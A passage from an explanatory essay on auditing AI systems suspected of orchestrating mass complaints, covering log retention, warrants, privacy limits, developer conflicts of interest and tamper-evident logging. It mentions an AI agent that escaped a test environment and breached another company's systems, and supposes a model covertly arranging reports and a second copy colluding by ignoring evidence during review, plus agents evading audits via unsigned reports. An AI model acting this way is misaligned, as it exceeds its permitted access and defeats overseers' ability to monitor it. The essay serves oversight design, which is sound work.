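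The logs needed to trace a report may also be deleted before anyone looks for them. Anthropic still had the Philadelphia transcript after 72 days because it was part of the company's own testing. OpenAI's standard policy for businesses that build on its models has been to delete abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. If an orchestrator waited two months before sending a report, logs from before the wait could already be gone. Keeping everything for years would prevent this, but the company would also be storing years of its users' medical questions and legal problems.

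Investigators have already used AI companies' records in this way. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported what it called the first known warrant asking OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts. Homeland Security agents were investigating a child abuse website and wanted the account behind two prompts that a suspect had told an undercover agent about. The agents had a serious crime and two specific texts to search for. A judge would have much less reason to sign a warrant over thirty accurate complaints about signs and late accounts.

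The loss of privacy depends largely on what the AI company is asked. "Did your system write this complaint?" affects one text. "Who has asked your system for help with a complaint against a landlord?" would expose many people, most of them honest, and a landlord with friends in the office that received the list would want to see it. A law could allow only the first kind of question. The company would answer yes or no and preserve the matching records, but it would disclose the account only if a judge found other evidence of a common origin. Even a yes could harm an honest complainant if officials took the use of AI as a sign of bad faith.

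### When the developer's system is the suspect

A developer has a conflict of interest when the evidence is in its own logs and the suspected orchestrator is its own AI system. The company may lose customers or face lawsuits if it finds something. If the targets are campaigning for limits on AI, the company may also benefit from the reports, even if it had no part in them. Developers do sometimes report against their own interest. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the Philadelphia tip when nobody outside the company had reason to suspect it. But outsiders learn only about the cases a company finds and chooses to publish. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight organisation Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification", according to Bot Mutiny.

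The company's tools can also miss evidence. In the large search of transcripts, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million records of Claude's own behaviour. This is a sensible way to read so much text, and the review found the four known cases again. But if a model were deliberately arranging reports, another copy might share its aims and ignore the evidence. Using a different company's model would reduce this risk, as would having people read a random sample of the records that the reviewer cleared.

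A model that acts outside its intended environment may leave no complete record. The Straits Times mentions an OpenAI agent that broke out of its testing environment during a security evaluation and breached systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. Once an agent is on someone else's computers, the developer's log may record how it left but little of what it did afterwards.

Outside parties can make it harder to alter a log later. Each day, the developer could convert its log into a short hash, as in the search for copied complaints, and deposit the hash with a regulator or court. The hash reveals nothing about users' conversations, but if anyone later changed a line in the log, the log would no longer match the hash. This protects only what the developer recorded, so if an agent prevented an entry from being written, the hash would still be valid.

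Signed requests could reveal missing entries in the developer's log, because the recipient keeps a copy that the developer cannot erase. An auditor could take a random sample of signed reports from complaints offices and ask the developer for the matching transcripts. A missing transcript would show that the log was incomplete, and the developer could hardly deny sending a request that bore its signature. The auditor would need to see only the sampled transcripts, so other users' conversations could stay private. This check would miss any agent that sent its reports unsigned or through thirty volunteers.
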